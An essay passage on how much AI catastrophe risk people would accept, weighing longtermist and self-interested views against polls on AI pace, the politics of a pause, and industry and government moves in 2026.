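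The best longtermist reply is that today's danger may be temporary. According to a forum *Summary* of Thorstad's companion paper, this "time of perils" hypothesis requires fewer than 50 centuries of high risk, followed by a risk below 1% per century, with each century more valuable than the last. Thorstad is unconvinced by the arguments that growing wisdom could lower the risk, or that the risk could rise and then fall as societies become richer. Many people who worry about AI think the risk could fall in another way, with a superintelligence under human control preventing wars and engineered pandemics. Nobody has shown that it could, but even a 1% chance of a billion safe years would add ten million years to humanity's expected future.

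That reply makes getting AI right enormously valuable again, but a tiny cut in AI risk still wouldn't justify a year's delay. While humanity waits for the superintelligence that would end the other dangers, it remains exposed to them, which adds about 0.07 percentage points of risk each year. A longtermist who believes in the time of perils should therefore require a cut in AI risk close to the lower guess for common sense before accepting a year's delay.

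## What the public says when asked about the gamble

The forum participants who estimated what a year's delay is worth were guessing at the commonsense view, and most other estimates infer what people would accept from wages, pensions or questions about pollution. Pollsters have asked the public about AI itself, but mostly about one part of the gamble at a time, such as how safe AI should be or how fast it should arrive. In their answers, people are far more cautious than the formulas imply.

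### As safe as flying

In 2025 researchers at the University of Queensland surveyed 933 Australians. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% expect AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. Noetel paraphrases the question instead of quoting it, and "expect" could mean that people predict such safety or demand it. They must mostly demand it, since only 23% trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

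Noetel, a psychologist at the university, puts the risk of dying on a flight at 1 in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year. He compares this with forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. He concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times as dangerous as flying, or 30,000 times if AI experts are right.

He doesn't show the steps, but the two multiples imply 600,000 and 4.5 million expected deaths a year. Over 75 years, the lower figure comes to 45 million. A 2% chance that everyone dies would mean 160 million expected deaths, so the calculation must include catastrophes that most people survive. For example, a 0.4% chance that everyone dies plus a 1.6% chance that a tenth of humanity dies would give about 45 million.

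The comparison mixes different units. Passengers face the risk of a flight each time they board, the 150 deaths are a yearly total, and extinction could happen only once. The limit on AI risk derived from aviation depends heavily on whether AI has to match the risk per flight or the deaths per year.

| What AI has to match | Highest probability that everyone dies by 2100 |
|---|---|
| The risk of one flight, counting the launch of superintelligence as a single flight | 1 in 30 million |
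| Aviation's yearly deaths, for 75 years | 1 in 710,000 |
| The risk of one flight each time someone uses AI, at a billion uses a day | 1 in 9,000 |

A 2% chance of extinction would exceed these limits by a factor of between 180 and 600,000. Noetel is therefore right that expert estimates are far above the standard people say they want, but the figure of 4,000 has little meaning.

The aviation standard is also not an acceptable risk in the sense used by Jones and Bostrom. With a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, a passenger should pay about 33 cents to avoid the risk of one flight. Someone who values a trip at $500 more than the ticket price should still board if the risk were 1 in 20,000, or 1,500 times the real risk. Passengers expect flights to be much safer than that because they know airlines can do better, and they would probably expect the same of lifts and bridges.

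### Twenty more years, or a ten-year wait

Some of the survey's other questions are more useful because respondents had to weigh the risk against benefits or delay. Half wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. And 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%. Noetel adds that even 50-year delays have majority support.

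When asked about longer lives, people gave a median acceptable risk of around 1%. By the formula for acceptable risk, a person with 40 years left who discounts the future at 3% should accept about 15% for 20 more years of ordinary life, even if they care nothing about the climate. They would accept only 1% if their continuation value (F) were about 17, but most people's answers about extinction implied an F below 0.6. The same person would also accept only 1% if they cared only about their own life and thought they had just a 6% chance of getting the 20 years.

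The question about delay comes closest to measuring how large a cut in risk the public would require for each year of waiting. Four in five respondents would wait ten years to cut the risk by 4.5 percentage points, so they require at most 0.45 points a year. That figure lies between the forum participants' two main guesses at the common-sense requirement, 0.1 and 1. Someone who counted every death equally and believed AI would prevent all ordinary deaths would require about 0.7 points a year, and so would refuse to wait.

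If a 50-year delay produced the same reduction, its supporters would have a price of at most 0.09. Most adults alive today would be dead or very old when it ended. People who support such a delay are either thinking of later generations or don't think AI could save their own lives.

Noetel's article doesn't define "catastrophic", so respondents may have imagined something much milder than everyone dying. Nothing in his summary suggests that they were told how many people would die during the wait, including some whom AI might have saved. He uses the findings to argue for stricter regulation.

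No good survey seems to have asked a representative sample about the whole gamble, which would mean stating a probability that everyone dies, describing benefits as large as those in the models, and asking for the highest risk worth taking. One website asks visitors to imagine a global vote on superintelligence. It offers a 90% chance of utopia, in which people live as long as they want and are all richer than today's richest person, and a 10% chance of extinction. But its voters are not a representative sample, because they found the site and chose to vote.

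### Superintelligence, long life and plenty

Since early 2025 an amateur pollster has surveyed Americans through a commercial service that pays people to answer questions online. Only 6% of respondents thought building superintelligent AI would be a good idea, and 75% thought it would be a bad one. Support was higher (12%) and opposition lower (69%) for AI that repeatedly improves itself, although many researchers expect such AI to become superintelligent.

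Each question went to between 200 and 500 people, so the margin of error is four to seven percentage points. The pollster weighted the answers to match the census, but people who fill in surveys for gift cards may differ from other Americans in ways that weighting can't correct. The pollster also withheld the name of the service, so nobody else can check its methods. None of these problems could turn opposition of 75% to 6% into support. More important, many respondents didn't expect the technology they were judging to exist. In mid-2025 only 25% thought superhuman AI would ever be possible, and 35% did about six months later.

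The same polls asked about the benefits without mentioning any danger. Two-thirds of respondents (66%) would choose to live forever in perfect health if they could change their minds later, and 14% would not. The result hardly changed when the pollster told respondents to assume that overpopulation and inequality were no longer problems. Respondents were less keen for society to prioritize longer lives, with 35% saying that technology to extend healthy life should be a top priority for humanity and 35% saying it should not.

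Great wealth was much less popular. Only 51% thought the world would be better if robots did all the unwanted work and everyone could live well while doing whatever they liked, and 25% opposed this. In a version where goods appeared by magic, at nobody's expense, support fell to 38% and opposition rose to 34%. Multiplying everyone's inflation-adjusted income by ten appealed to 39%.

In Jones's model, a tenfold rise in consumption always makes people better off, by 15% if risk aversion (γ) is 2 and by 38% if it is 1. The respondents may have doubted that prices would stay the same, or feared that life without necessary work would feel empty. Some people also say no to any hypothetical they consider impossible. If any of the opposition is sincere, the models overstate what abundance is worth to ordinary people. The answers about living forever give more support to Bostrom's emphasis on longer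 life.

### Too fast, but not to be stopped

Polls with larger and better samples mostly ask about the speed of AI development. In February 2026, 63% of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The share who said it was moving too fast was 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and 64% in a late September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, which recruits its respondents at random. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view, while 8% of all adults thought AI was developing too slowly.

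These figures show a stable majority but no clear trend. Pew also let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Among those with an opinion, about 75% chose "too quickly" in Pew's poll and 66% in AP-NORC's, but differences between the pollsters could easily explain that gap.

Other measures suggest that attitudes toward AI have become more negative. Gallup (2026) found that they had worsened after two years of improvement. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten adults in the same survey thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the share of people who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Even among daily users, 48% were worried, compared with half of all Americans.

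Public support for a pause depends on how the question describes it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September poll, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. But the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. That condition makes a pause easy to support because respondents can imagine the proof arriving within months, though a pause that lasted until nobody could doubt AI's safety might never end.

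*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked a fairer question by having people choose between four policies: speeding AI up, keeping the current pace, slowing down and pausing indefinitely.

The wording can bias the answer even when a pause isn't one of the options. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% preferred speed, even if that led to mistakes. Few people will choose an option that mentions mistakes, and neither option mentioned lives that a breakthrough might save.

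Forced choices also hide moderate opinions. A January 2026 survey of 2,010 Australians found that the most popular policy was a balance between safety and innovation. When the survey removed that option, 69% chose strict rules over minimal ones (Calabrese, 2026, *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first*).

Few people feel strongly enough about AI to vote on it. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered American voters. Half said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last among 13 issues voters cared about. The poll's client was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed, so it had no obvious reason to play the issue down.

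### Trouble with small probabilities

In October 2025 the polling company Roy Morgan asked 1,413 Australians whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades, and 75% said no. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The polls differ in country and date, but the different questions probably explain more of the gap. Someone who sees a 2% chance of extinction could reasonably answer no to Roy Morgan's question and still tell Quinnipiac they are concerned.

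Asking for a percentage doesn't solve the problem. Rethink Priorities (2023) asked American adults for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and estimated a median of 15% and a mean of 26%. The most common answer was about 1%. In an earlier survey by the organisation that used a verbal scale, 66% of people called this outcome "not at all likely", a description few people would give to a 15% chance. The figures are too old to describe opinion now, but they show how much the form of the answer matters.

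Some questionnaires can't record small probabilities. The 2024 survey that offered a choice of four policies used a slider from 0% to 100% in one-percentage-point steps, so a respondent who believed the risk was 0.1% had to answer either 0% or 1%, which is ten times too high.

This difficulty also affects the Queensland answers. Respondents may have read 5% as "dangerous" and 0.5% as "safe", in which case they might support a ten-year delay almost as readily if it cut the risk only from 5% to 4%. Most people also supported a delay five times as long, which suggests they weren't weighing years against percentage points very closely. Those who refused a 1% risk may have been refusing any risk of catastrophe.

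People may not have extinction in mind even when a question is about losing control of AI. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people rated things AI might do within ten years. They gave a risk score of 57% to AI that humans can no longer control and 67% to AI that supervises people's private lives. People who thought losing control meant human extinction would be unlikely to rate it as less risky than surveillance.

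### Risks that people don't choose

Even people who understand the numbers may tolerate less risk from AI than from an operation they have chosen. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates per hour of exposure for various activities with their benefits. He concluded that, for similar benefits, people tolerate roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation. He also found that the risk people tolerate rises roughly with the cube of the benefit.

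A person might accept a 44% risk for 1,400 years of ordinary life, and dividing that by 1,000 would give 0.04%. This figure is only an illustration, because Starr studied risks that kill a few people at a time, and his results were sensitive to how he measured the benefits. He also assumed that people approve of the risks they live with, but they may have had no way to reduce them.

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues avoided that assumption by asking people directly. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, how much safer each of 30 activities and technologies would have to be, or how much more dangerous it could become, to reach an acceptable level of risk. The participants thought most existing risks were too high, but would accept more risk from things they considered more beneficial. They set stricter limits for risks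 that were involuntary, unfamiliar or hard to control.

The sample was small and unusual, but the pattern helps explain attitudes to AI. Only a few companies and governments would choose when to launch superintelligence, nobody has experience of it, and its failure could kill everyone at once. Nuclear power had many of the same features, and the participants judged it harshly even though it had killed very few people.

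Dread, another quality that Fischhoff and his colleagues measured, can reflect what people value or a mistake about the odds. A person may dread extinction because it would kill their children and end everything they hope will outlast them. They may also dread it because films have made a machine uprising easy to picture, so they think one is more likely than the evidence suggests.

### Doubts about the benefits and the builders

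The models assume that AI brings large benefits if nothing goes wrong, but many people don't expect those benefits. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found optimism alongside growing worry. In the Gallup survey, nearly eight in ten adults thought AI would reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, and only 6% expected an increase. Anyone who expects to be poorer and no healthier even if AI works as intended should accept no risk, because in the formula their V₁ is below V₀.

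Adults under 30 were the most negative in that survey, and nearly half thought AI did more harm than good. Bostrom's model also gives the young a reason to wait longer, but fear of losing work explains their answers better than any calculation about life expectancy.

Only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and 39% told AP-NORC that neither political party could do a good job of handling it. So a respondent who is told that the risk is 1% may assume that the company developing the AI has understated it, or that the company's owners will keep most of the gains.

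### Errors, beliefs and values

The Queensland respondents could have refused a 1% risk without holding any extreme view. The table starts with someone who has 40 years left to live, discounts the future at 3% and would gain 20 ordinary years. It then adds one moderate assumption at a time. The assumptions are illustrative, and the table leaves out the benefit of solving climate change.

| Assumption added | Highest stated risk they would accept |
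|---|---|
| Only their own life matters | 15% |
| Humanity's continuation is worth 0.6 of their remaining life | 10% |
| The extra years have only a 50% chance of arriving | 5.3% |
| A harm counts twice as much as an equal benefit | 2.7% |
| The true risk is double the stated one | 1.4% |

Caring about humanity's survival and giving harm more weight than an equal benefit are both values. A calculation of what citizens could rationally accept is supposed to use their values, so it should include both, and leaving them out doesn't make the result more objective.

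Doubts about the benefits and the stated risk are beliefs that may be right or wrong, so a calculation should use the best available estimates instead of assuming that developers will deliver everything they promise. The public has some reason to doubt the benefits, since the Forecasting Research Institute's experts also expected rapid AI progress to leave people hardly any more satisfied with life. But if a 10% risk forecast already allows for careless developers, raising it because people distrust AI companies would count the same danger twice.

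People who object to having a risk imposed on them are also expressing a value, but it concerns who may decide, not how much risk is worth taking. Dividing a person's acceptable risk by Starr's factor of 1,000 would confuse these two judgements and imply that the objection disappears once the risk is low enough. Some people would want a vote however small the risk.

Misreading small probabilities is an error, as is giving a different answer because a survey offers a slider instead of a list of words. Correcting such errors could raise or lower people's tolerance for risk. Someone who hears "1%" and thinks "quite likely" would accept more risk if they understood the number, while someone who took "catastrophic" to mean a severe recession would accept less after learning it meant everyone's death.

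## What the gap means for the politics of a pause

Most people tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, but in the models, a self-interested person often does best by waiting only a short time. How much this gap matters for a pause depends on how much safer each year of waiting would make AI.

### Three voters

Suppose launching transformative AI today would carry a 2%, 10% or 30% risk of catastrophe, and each year's pause would lower that risk by 0.05, 0.5 or 2 percentage points. Suppose also that a voter cares only about their own life and has a 0.7% chance of dying in the next year, the world average, and that a successful launch would prevent that death. A year's pause is worthwhile to this voter only if it cuts the risk by at least 0.7 × (1 − p) percentage points, where p is the risk of catastrophe from launching today. That is 0.69 points at a risk of 2%, 0.63 at 10% and 0.49 at 30%.

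A parent has the same chance of dying, but a catastrophe would also kill their children and end the family line. If they consider a catastrophe seven times as bad as their own death alone, they would wait a year to cut the risk by about 0.1 percentage points. A longtermist who expects humanity to last a billion years, and sees no other threat to it, would wait a year for almost any cut.

| Yearly cut in risk | Self-interested voter | Parent | Longtermist |
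|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | against a pause | against | for |
| 0.5 points | against at 2% and 10%, barely for at 30% | for | for |
| 2 points | for | for | for |

All three support a pause that cuts the risk by 2 percentage points a year, so if they disagree about a real proposal, at least one of them must doubt that it would achieve that much. If a pause cuts the risk by 0.5 points a year, they can agree on every fact and still vote differently. If it cuts the risk by only 0.05 points a year, the longtermist alone supports it. But if engineered pandemics and other dangers had a 0.07% chance of ending humanity each year, and AI would remove them, the longtermist would also oppose that pause at an AI risk of 2% or 10%.

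The level of risk, which people argue about most, hardly changes these votes. The level matters more if safety work removes a fixed share of the risk each year, because a pause then removes more from a larger risk. If the share is a tenth, a year's pause removes 0.2 percentage points from a 2% risk and 1 point from a 10% risk. The self-interested voter would support a pause only in the second case, while the parent would support one in both.

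The level of risk also matters if waiting achieves nothing and the choice is between now and never. With 40 years left to live, 1,400 to gain and no discounting, the self-interested voter would accept a risk of up to 97%, and the parent only about 14%. At a 30% risk, the parent would therefore want a permanent ban. A longtermist might not, if they think humanity needs advanced AI to settle other star systems, and the parent would then be the strongest opponent of AI.

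Some disputes over a pause are clearly about facts. In one online exchange, a supporter and a sceptic of pauses agreed that a one-year pause would have to cut the risk by more than 0.7 percentage points to benefit people alive today. The supporter thought a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI would have about half the benefit of a ten-year one and cut the risk by at least ten points. The sceptic thought the total risk was not much more than 10%, so hardly any policy could cut it by ten points. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a global ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, don't need longtermism to make their case either. They think doom is almost certain, and at a risk of 99% even the self-interested voter would refuse to launch.

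### Whose values, and whose consent

Some people in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, want campaigners to leave future generations out of the argument. They say that if AI has even a 1% chance of killing everyone within a lifetime, concern for living people is reason enough to act. Shulman and Thornley use this argument to defend spending to prevent catastrophes. It works well for safety research, which costs living people little, but less well for a pause. One critic considers a two-year pause that halves a 2% risk. Each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe falls by one percentage point, but about 1.4% of people die of other causes during the pause. A campaigner who appeals only to living people's interests has to show that a pause would do better than this, or give children more weight than the critic does.

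The same critic, who judges people's values by how they spend their time and money, objects that a long pause on longtermist grounds would impose the values of a small minority. In the critic's thought experiment, either everyone enjoys a good century and humanity then dies out, or humanity survives but everyone now alive dies in misery. Most people would probably prefer the good century, but that only shows they care about something besides humanity's survival. Few longtermists would choose the misery for themselves either, and a pause wouldn't require it.

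The objection is strongest against pauses that would achieve very little each year or last a very long time. Some longtermists have proposed a "long reflection" before humanity takes any irreversible step, and one suggested it might last a million years. The objection is weaker against the ten-year delay that four in five Australians supported in the Queensland survey, since nobody imposed longtermism on them.

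Developers face a similar charge, since they are an even smaller minority. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September saying that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed. He believes the company is doing its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Even if most citizens would accept a 10% risk for much longer lives, nobody has asked them, and the people taking the risk on their behalf stand to become very rich.

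Supporters of faster AI development can answer that people who die during a pause haven't consented to the delay either, and that some of them might have lived if AI had come sooner. But most people see a moral difference between exposing someone to a new danger and failing to rescue them from an old one. A pause also leaves open the choice to go ahead later, though not for those who die before it ends.

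Häggström's proposal of majority consent is more practical than giving everyone a veto. A majority of the three voters would choose a pause that removed 0.5 points of risk a year and reject one that removed 0.05. The parent would cast the deciding vote each time, so neither pure self-interest nor longtermism would decide the outcome.

### Old and young, home and abroad

A single average death rate hides a large conflict between generations. An American in their thirties has about a 0.25% chance of dying in a year, and one aged 80 has roughly a 5% chance. If the risk from AI is 10% and both care only about themselves, the younger person should support a pause that cuts that risk by more than about 0.2 percentage points a year. The older person should support a pause only if it cuts the risk by more than 4.5 points a year, which is more than the most effective pause in the table achieves.

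Older people may not vote that way, since many care about their grandchildren, and Bostrom notes that people may misjudge or hide their interests. He also says delay could perpetuate itself. If the people with influence over a launch are never very old or very sick, each new group may have its own reasons to wait a few more decades.

Citizens of the country that leads in AI might gain more than others, but everyone would share the danger. People in other countries have no vote on what American or Chinese companies do.

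In the leading countries, the usual argument against a pause is that rivals would keep going. "We can't pause," Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said, because "the Chinese won't pause", Axios reports. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. His prediction that China won't pause could be wrong, since nobody has tested it with a serious offer. His claim that nothing else would matter is a value judgement that treats losing the race as about as bad as a catastrophe.

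Even someone who cares only about avoiding extinction has reason to worry about rivals. Suppose a year's pause in the United States would cut the risk of extinction from an American launch from 10% to 8%, but would give a rival a 20% chance of launching first, with an 18% risk of extinction. The overall risk would still be 10%, so the pause would not make anyone safer. If the rival agreed to pause too, the risk would fall to 8%.

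### How a pause could fail

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits of AI. A supporter of pausing answered most of them in the online debate about the paper.

| What could go wrong | Reply |
|---|---|
| The pause comes too early, looks pointless and makes people less willing to pause later | Perhaps true of a pause in 2023, but unlikely in 2026 |
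| Bad rules produce paperwork instead of safety | That is a failure to get a real pause, and speeding up could still be riskier |
| Work goes underground or moves to less careful developers and countries | Same reply |
| An exemption for national security shifts AI into the military | Same reply |
| Countries cheat on a treaty, or fight over accusations of cheating | Same reply |
| A recession makes people pessimistic and increases conflict | The economy doesn't depend on AGI and prospered without AI |
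| The world spends longer exposed to existing AI and to other dangers | More advanced AI could just as easily add to the dangers |
| Enforcement pushes the world towards totalitarian rule | Controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons haven't, and large data centers are no harder to control |
| Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends | A real pause would stop that progress too |
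| Campaigning breeds extremism and polarises opinion | Bostrom's own paper isn't helping |
| AI companies close ranks and sideline safety researchers | They are already doing so |
| A short pause hardens into a permanent ban | A global pause would end once the world agreed that AI was safe, or that the risk was worth taking |
| People ignore the warnings, nothing happens, and they stop listening | None |
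| The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic value and intensifies competition between countries | None |

Someone deciding whether to campaign for a pause can choose only to attempt one, so they have to count the chance of a botched pause, even if it wouldn't be a real pause. Suppose the risk is 10%, and an attempt has a 30% chance of producing a good one-year pause that removes 2 percentage points. If the attempt fails, it delays nothing and adds half a point. On average the attempt removes a quarter of a point, and all three voters should support it, though the self-interested voter only just. If failure would add a full point instead, the attempt would raise the risk on average and all three should oppose it, so longtermists have as much reason as anyone to fear a badly designed pause.

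The problem of a sudden leap is also harder than the reply suggests. Governments can count large data centers, but they can't easily stop people from thinking of better algorithms. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that the likely jump in capabilities would grow as the pause went on. People would see the jump coming and might keep extending the pause because of it, which could lead to a permanent prohibition that nobody had chosen.

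Bostrom thinks the danger of a pause depends on who pauses. A company ahead of its rivals can use its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but present leads last only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but with more risk of bureaucracy and military exemptions. A strict worldwide ban would leave fewer places to cheat, but development could not continue anywhere if the ban outlived its purpose. Bostrom sees some promise in a narrower deal in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and might let inspectors check that their biggest AI centers were idle.

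The United States came close to a moratorium on a single model in June 2026, when the government used export controls against Anthropic's Claude Fable. Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, called the way officials did it a "clown show" but welcomed the precedent, because nobody could still claim that the government was unable to stop an AI model. Prakash Narayanan, a host of the programme, worried that such improvised action looks selective and vengeful. The episode supports both views, because the government acted within days but without a clear public reason or any plan for what should happen during the pause.

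### Jobs, children and extinction

If politicians respond to pressure, campaigners need to know which dangers make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least persuasive of four randomly chosen messages each time.

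Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second-last in most groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Respondents aged 65 and over reacted most strongly to the messages about children and jobs. If they cared only about themselves, they should be the most eager to hurry, so this is some evidence that many older people would vote more like the parent.

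Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction, and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Nuclear war doesn't fit this explanation easily, because the 1983 film *The Day After* did move the public. The researchers answer that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. By that reasoning, a serious AI accident could make warnings about extinction much more persuasive.

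The test has limits. The researchers who ran it work for campaign and policy organisations that want to mobilise the public. It used only three messages per theme, so one odd message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. It also only ranked messages against each other, so existential risk could come last even if it moved many people. And it didn't measure political action, such as signing a petition or calling a politician. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

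The results also don't show how much risk people would accept. A person might think extinction is far worse than unemployment and still be more willing to sign a petition about jobs, because they expect to lose theirs or can imagine what a law would do about unemployment. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, on people with everyday worries about AI: "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet."

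Some writers want to use those worries. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that it may be better to let some AI accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban than to prevent them all. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, think accidents are too unpredictable to rely on and may come too late. They propose using anger about lost jobs instead, since labour movements already know how to organise across borders. They argue that slow change would let workers adapt and blame themselves, so people who fear extinction might even support faster automation in the short run and oppose policies that would soften its effects.

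They concede that this is ethically dubious. Some people would have to speed up the harm while others organised its victims, and the plan might collapse if the public learned of it. Mass unemployment could also bring authoritarian governments to power and make war more likely. A ban won this way would do little to answer the complaint about consent, because voters would have agreed to protect their jobs without being asked about extinction.

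The motive behind a ban could also affect how much it improves safety. Workers who want to keep their jobs have no particular reason to fund safety research or to lift the ban once AI is safe. Sterri and Skjelbred accept that an angry public might stigmatise or prohibit alignment research along with other AI work, though they hope labour movements would distinguish the two. Bostrom thinks a pause is more likely to become permanent if it grows out of a general movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. The politics most likely to produce a pause could therefore produce one that lowers the risk very little each year, which neither the parent nor the self-interested voter would want.

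### Calls from inside the companies

In 2026 the strongest public calls to slow down came from people building AI. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, Axios reports. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower growth in AI capabilities. He wants some delay even though he knows the harm it can do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

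In November, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that AI development is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. That makes the yearly fall in risk more important than any single level of acceptable risk. It also leaves a great deal to the builders' judgement. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

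*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. If the six weeks pushed back all of AI's benefits by the same amount, about seven million people would die in that time. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, the self-interested voter would accept the delay only if it lowered that risk by at least about 0.07 percentage points. That seems a small reduction, but nobody outside the company can check whether the delay achieves it.

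On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They say that society must decide how far superintelligence should go, but they don't propose a way for it to decide.

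They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki had proposed the idea a week earlier and published OpenAI's scores, and Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December with Anthropic's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the measure an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Perplexity doesn't account for the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so companies could obey the limit and put more effort into that stage.

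Ivanov estimates the size of the loophole in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models that anyone can download, performance at a given perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models' performance did. If the leading companies' private models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Two years under such a cap would then delay AI by about one year. The self-interested voter would want that year to cut a 10% risk by 0.63 percentage points, and the parent would want it to cut the risk by about 0.09.

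These proposals are evidence of what some well-informed people fear, but we can infer little from them about how much risk the public would tolerate. Companies also sometimes lobby against oversight. New York politician Alex Bores noted in September that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states.

### Courts, summits and ballots

Even a modest agreement between companies faces legal trouble. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law for talks about safety. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber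 of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed official guidance. The lawsuit gives companies a reason to leave any joint limit to governments, but it was brought by only a few customers and doesn't show how many people would rather have better chatbots sooner.

Governments have so far promised little. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limit on risk, and that the United States and China did not sign. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI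 oversight within a year* (2026). Neither initiative commits anyone to a pause or specifies a level of risk that citizens could accept or reject.

The local votes on data centers are different, because ordinary people cast them and they had consequences. On 3 November, Americans in ten states voted on 41 measures to restrict construction and sided against data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents complained of electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

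Someone who thought the risk of extinction was zero could have voted the same way for any of those reasons, and someone terrified of superintelligence could have voted for a data center because the town needed the tax revenue. So we can't infer from the votes whether people would accept a 1% risk or a 20% one. The votes do show that local drawbacks can turn voters against AI even when it ranks low among national issues. If enough towns refuse data centers, they could slow AI without anyone deciding on a pause. A shortage of data centers would postpone new medicines just as a planned delay would, but it wouldn't by itself pay for any safety research, and the companies might build somewhere else.
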